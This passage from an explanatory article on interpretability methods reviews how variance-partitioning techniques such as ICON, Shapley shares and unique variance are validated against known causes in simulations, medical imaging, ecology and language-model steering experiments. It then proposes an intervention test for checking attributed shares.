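Rane and colleagues also include the outcome that the network predicts, such as the diagnosis, among the concepts. A concept that merely correlates with the diagnosis is then not automatically credited with all the variance the two share.

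### A simulation with known causes

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on artificial images of coloured shapes. They trained 90 networks to predict a yes-or-no outcome from these images, using six causal scenarios, five layer widths and three random starts. The simulation had 100 concepts, of which 85 had no influence on the images.

| Type of concept | Number | Affects the image |
|---|---|---|
| Influences both image and outcome | 2 | Yes |
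| Influences only the image | 13 | Yes |
| Influences only the outcome | 3 | No |
| Correlated with one of the 15 that affect the image (0.2, 0.4 or 0.6) | 60 | No |
| Independent of everything else | 22 | No |

A concept that doesn't affect the image can't affect the network, so its true share is zero. For the other concepts, the researchers used the interventional share. They could estimate it from ordinary test images because they had sampled these concepts independently and nothing else influenced them. In that case, averaging over images that have a concept gives the same result as setting it by hand.

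Each method received 500 images and 30 of the concepts. To score a method, the researchers rescaled the estimated and true shares so that each set added up to 1, summed the absolute differences and halved the result. An error of 0.34 means that 34 percent of the total went to the wrong concepts.

| | Earlier inner layer | Later inner layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
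| Best of seven other methods | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

In the earlier inner layer, the best alternative was the R² of each concept alone. In the later inner layer and at the output, it was unique variance, which the paper calls "partial R²", a term that usually means something else. Shapley shares were among the seven alternatives, so their error was at least 0.52 in the earlier inner layer and 0.39 in the later one. In these two layers, 65 to 79 percent of each alternative's error came from either concepts that influence both image and outcome or inert concepts correlated with active ones.

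Correlation hardly affected ICON's scores. When the correlation between inert and active concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the share that went to the inert ones grew by a factor of 8 to 16 when the researchers used each concept's R² alone, but by at most 1.2 with ICON. Unique variance and regression coefficients were similarly stable, but even without any correlation they gave the inert concepts 3 to 7 times as much as ICON did.

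### Why the simulation favours ICON

The simulation's design suits a rule that gives shared variance to the strongest concept. Every correlated pair the researchers built in consists of an active concept and an inert one, so the active concept should get everything the two share. The active concepts are independent of each other, so two real causes rarely have shared variance to divide. The outcome comes closest to creating such a case, because it stands in for an unobserved signal in the image and correlates with the two concepts that influence both image and outcome.

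The running example shows what can happen when both sources are active. The table scores three rules as in the simulation, with the interventional shares as the truth. In the first column, harmfulness is the only cause of h, and the other source is the inert malice rating from earlier, which has a 0.8 correlation with harmfulness.

| Error | Malice is inert | Harmfulness causes hostility | Hostility causes harmfulness | Common cause |
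|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest first (ICON's rule) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Unique variance | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Shapley | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

ICON's rule assigns the shares correctly when one source is inert. But if hostility causes harmfulness, the rule misassigns 45 percent of the total, and the Shapley shares are much closer to the correct ones. A simulation with correlated active concepts could therefore have ranked the methods differently.

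The researchers also recorded every concept without error, which matters for a rule based on strength. If the harm rating has a reliability of 0.5, the malice rating has the higher correlation with h. ICON's rule then gives malice 87 percent of the explained variance, even though malice has no effect.

With enough data, unique variance also gives inert concepts a share of zero, so the rule for dividing overlap can't fully explain why it did worse than ICON in the inner layers. Overfitting is a likely explanation. With 500 images and about 30 predictors, a pure-noise concept adds about 0.2 percent to the ordinary R² on average, and 30 of them add about 6 percent. The simulation supports this, since unique variance needed about 5,000 images to match ICON's error in the later inner layer. Adjusted R² would have made the comparison fairer. Still, most audits have only a few hundred labelled examples,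 so an advantage in small samples is useful whatever its cause.

### Skin lesions and brain scans

In the skin-cancer test, Rane and colleagues varied how much networks relied on a microscope artifact as a shortcut. They trained ten networks on images in which between 0 and 90 percent of the melanomas had the artifact. As that percentage rose, ICON attributed more of the output variance explained by the concepts and diagnoses to the artifact, from about zero to 43 percent. Among the nine networks trained with the artifact, real reliance on it, measured as the accuracy lost when it was absent, rose from 0.2 to 7 percentage points.

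In the network that never saw the artifact during training, ICON gave it less than 1 percent in the last two layers, however often it coincided with melanoma in the test images, while a linear probe gave it up to 12 percent. ICON correctly found the artifact in the early layers, since it was visible in the images. This is good evidence that ICON can detect a learned shortcut and reject an unlearned one, but here too the correlated artifact was inert.

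For brain scans, nobody knows the true shares, so the researchers looked for other evidence. One network predicted from scans whether people binge drink, with 60 percent accuracy. ICON attributed about 40 percent of the variance in the network's output to sex and almost no additional variance to drinking. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53 percent, close to chance. This intervention on the training data supports ICON's finding that the network mostly recognised sex.

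A second network estimated people's ages with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed about 77 percent of its output to age and less than 1 percent to the other 30 concepts together, whereas the linear probe also ranked employment status and sex highly. The researchers tested whether eight of these 30 concepts were linked to the output after controlling for age and the other seven. Three were, and ICON had ranked the same three highest after age: scan date, reaction time and how often people drank alcohol. This supports ICON's ranking, but not the exact shares of 0.1 to 0.4 percent.

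### Tests in ecology

Ecologists have tested variation partitioning against known processes for longer. Gilbert and Bennett (2010), in *Partitioning variation in ecological communities*, simulated communities of species and applied the most common methods for separating the influence of environment from that of location. None of the methods estimated both shares correctly. Regressions on tables of species consistently underestimated the environment's share, and two popular ways of describing location often inflated R² by selecting superfluous variables.

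In *Disentangling spatial and environmental effects*, Viana, Keil and Jeliazkov (2022) ran 3,960 simulations with 20 species each. The abundance of each species was a weighted sum of its response to an environmental variable and an independent spatial pattern, plus noise. The weights ranged from all space to all environment. None of the methods they compared recovered both the environmental and spatial fractions perfectly. Generalised linear models and one version of boosted regression trees came closest, while most others underestimated the spatial fraction.

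Much of the error came from the fitted curves. For example, many simulated species thrived only in a narrow range of conditions. Redundancy analysis fits straight lines or simple parabolas, so it missed part of their response and attributed too little variance to the environment. Someone who fits a straight line to a network's response to harmfulness could make the same mistake. Viana and colleagues counted the shared variance as environmental and did not test it separately, so their results are mainly about how well the methods measure explained variance, and less about how to divide an overlap.

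Even accurate shares may not identify the process behind the data. Fox (2015), in *Variance partitioning methods for inferring the processes driving metacommunity structure*, built laboratory communities of single-celled organisms and controlled how fast they spread, how large their containers were and where each species started. The relevant environmental variables were known and sampling errors were small. The variance shares varied widely across treatments, replicates and time, but not systematically with the processes Fox had set.

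### Changing one attribute in a language model

No comparable test seems to exist for variance shares of a language model's hidden states. The nearest is *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests explanations of a model's predictions. It defines a causal graph for a kind of text, such as a CV, with equations for how each concept depends on its causes. A language model then writes the text from the resulting values. To intervene on a concept such as race, the researchers change its value, recompute the concepts that depend on it while keeping all the random terms fixed, and generate a new text.

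The difference between a model's predictions for the two texts is the true effect of the change. An explanation scores well if it ranks the effects of different changes correctly. Toker and colleagues found that the best methods compared similar texts using the representations of a model fine-tuned for the task, but even these methods had considerable room for improvement. Their setup could also test variance shares if somebody recorded the hidden states for each pair of texts.

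Experiments that edit hidden states show how correlated attributes change together. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used partial least squares to find directions in Llama 2 that predict its answers to questions such as when Karl Popper was born. They then moved the hidden states along a direction by varying amounts and correlated the size of the edit with the new answer.

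In the 13-billion-parameter version, edits along a birth-year direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the birth year the model gave and 0.68 with the death year. Across all the attributes tested, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended attribute and 0.58 for the others. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53, so edits were hardly specific to the intended attribute.

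The researchers point out that some of these side effects are arguably correct. People born later usually die later, so a model that changes someone's birth year should perhaps change the death year too. The running example has the same ambiguity, since the effect of harmfulness depends on whether hostility is allowed to change with it.

The experiment also shows that explained variance is a poor guide to the effect of an edit. Hidden states predicted the model's answers about population with an R² of at least 0.79, but its answers about elevation with an R² of only 0.43. Yet edits along the elevation direction changed the answers more consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.88 compared with 0.65 for population.

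One reason interventions have side effects is that the directions they use can mix attributes. Suppose a network represents harm along one direction and hostility along another, and the harmful prompts in a dataset also tend to be more hostile, by 0.6 units for every unit of harm. If an analyst estimates the harm direction by subtracting the average hidden state of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones, the result will contain hostility in the same proportion. Crossed prompts would prevent this, because the harmful and harmless sets would be equally hostile on average.

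Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, found signs of such mixing in newer models. A probe trained to read when people started working predicted their birth years better than a probe trained on birth years. The mixing was also lopsided. After controlling for the attribute each probe was trained on, the work-start probe still correlated with birth year at more than 0.4, while the birth-year probe correlated with the start of work at less than 0.2. They ran no interventions of their own, so these results suggest a cause of the side effects but don't prove it.

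Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects on a much larger scale. They steered three open-weight models by adding a direction for one behaviour, such as thoroughness, to the hidden states. Another model then scored the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect. A typical side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, whereas random directions changed it by about 0.007.

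The side effects often depended on which of two traits was steered. Steering one of the models towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had effects of opposite sign. Correlation and shared variance are the same in both directions, so they can't predict this asymmetry. The cosine between two steering directions can't predict it either, and it accounted for at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects. The best of five alternative similarity measures accounted for only 23 percent.

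Ong and colleagues did better with a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. They used unsteered text to learn how a change in one layer affects a later one, then used probes to estimate what the change would do to each behaviour. Their method predicted the right sign for 68 to 78 percent of the side effects it flagged as important. They made these predictions before any steering, and variance shares should likewise be computed before the interventions that test them.

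### Predict, intervene, compare

An intervention is most informative when the candidate methods predict different results. In the running example, hostility is better to change than harmfulness because its possible shares differ by a larger factor. If a share is interventional and the effect is linear, raising hostility by one standard deviation should change h by the square root of that share.

| Method | Hostility's share | Predicted change in h |
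|---|---|---|
| R² alone | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Shapley | 0.140 | 0.375 |
| Squared coefficient | 0.048 | 0.219 |
| Unique variance | 0.031 | 0.175 |

The sign of the predicted change comes from the coefficient. The test then has five steps:

1. Write down the predictions, and say whether harmfulness may change along with hostility or must stay fixed.
2. Draw a random sample of ordinary prompts that played no part in the original regression.
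3. Rewrite each prompt to be more hostile but equally harmful, and have raters score both versions on both scales. Also write a neutral paraphrase of each prompt, in case the network responds to the rewriting itself.
4. Run the network on the hostile version and the paraphrase, and subtract the two values of h.
5. Divide the average difference by the average increase in hostility, and compare the result with the predictions.

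With 200 prompts, the standard error should be at most about 0.08, even if rewriting changes everything else that affects h. That is small enough to distinguish 0.219 from 0.500, but distinguishing 0.219 from 0.175 would take thousands of prompts.

If the sources and the linear model are right, the result should be close to 0.219, since the rewrite changes only hostility. A result near zero would suggest that hostility's coefficient came from something that usually accompanies hostility, such as slang, or from errors in the harm ratings. A result near 0.500 would suggest that the original regression attributed too much of hostility's effect to harmfulness, perhaps because the hostility scores were noisy.

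A rewrite like this can't show whether harmfulness causes hostility, because it doesn't let hostility change in response to harmfulness. To test that, the analyst could give writers or a language model more or less harmful goals and let them choose their own tone. Raising harmfulness by one standard deviation should then raise h by 0.600 if harmful goals make writers hostile, and by 0.469 if they don't. Results from a language model would apply to how that model writes, which may differ from how people write.

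If h may respond nonlinearly to hostility, the analyst should write each prompt at several levels of hostility and average h at each level. The interventional share is the variance of these averages, weighted by how common each level is in ordinary prompts, divided by the variance of h.

Changing both sources together tests whether their effects add up. In the running example, raising both by one standard deviation should change h by 0.688, the sum of the two coefficients. The same test works for components. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) divided the relevant components of a language model into three groups and intervened on them in different combinations. An additive model of the three effects explained 57.2 percent of the variation in the results, and including every interaction raised this to only 57.8 percent.

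Three groups have only eight combinations, but each added group doubles the number. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that a complete causal account of n components needs 2^n runs of the network, which is more than a million for 20 components. It is more practical to test the few sources with the largest shares, some strongly overlapping pairs, and one or two sources that the analysis found unimportant.
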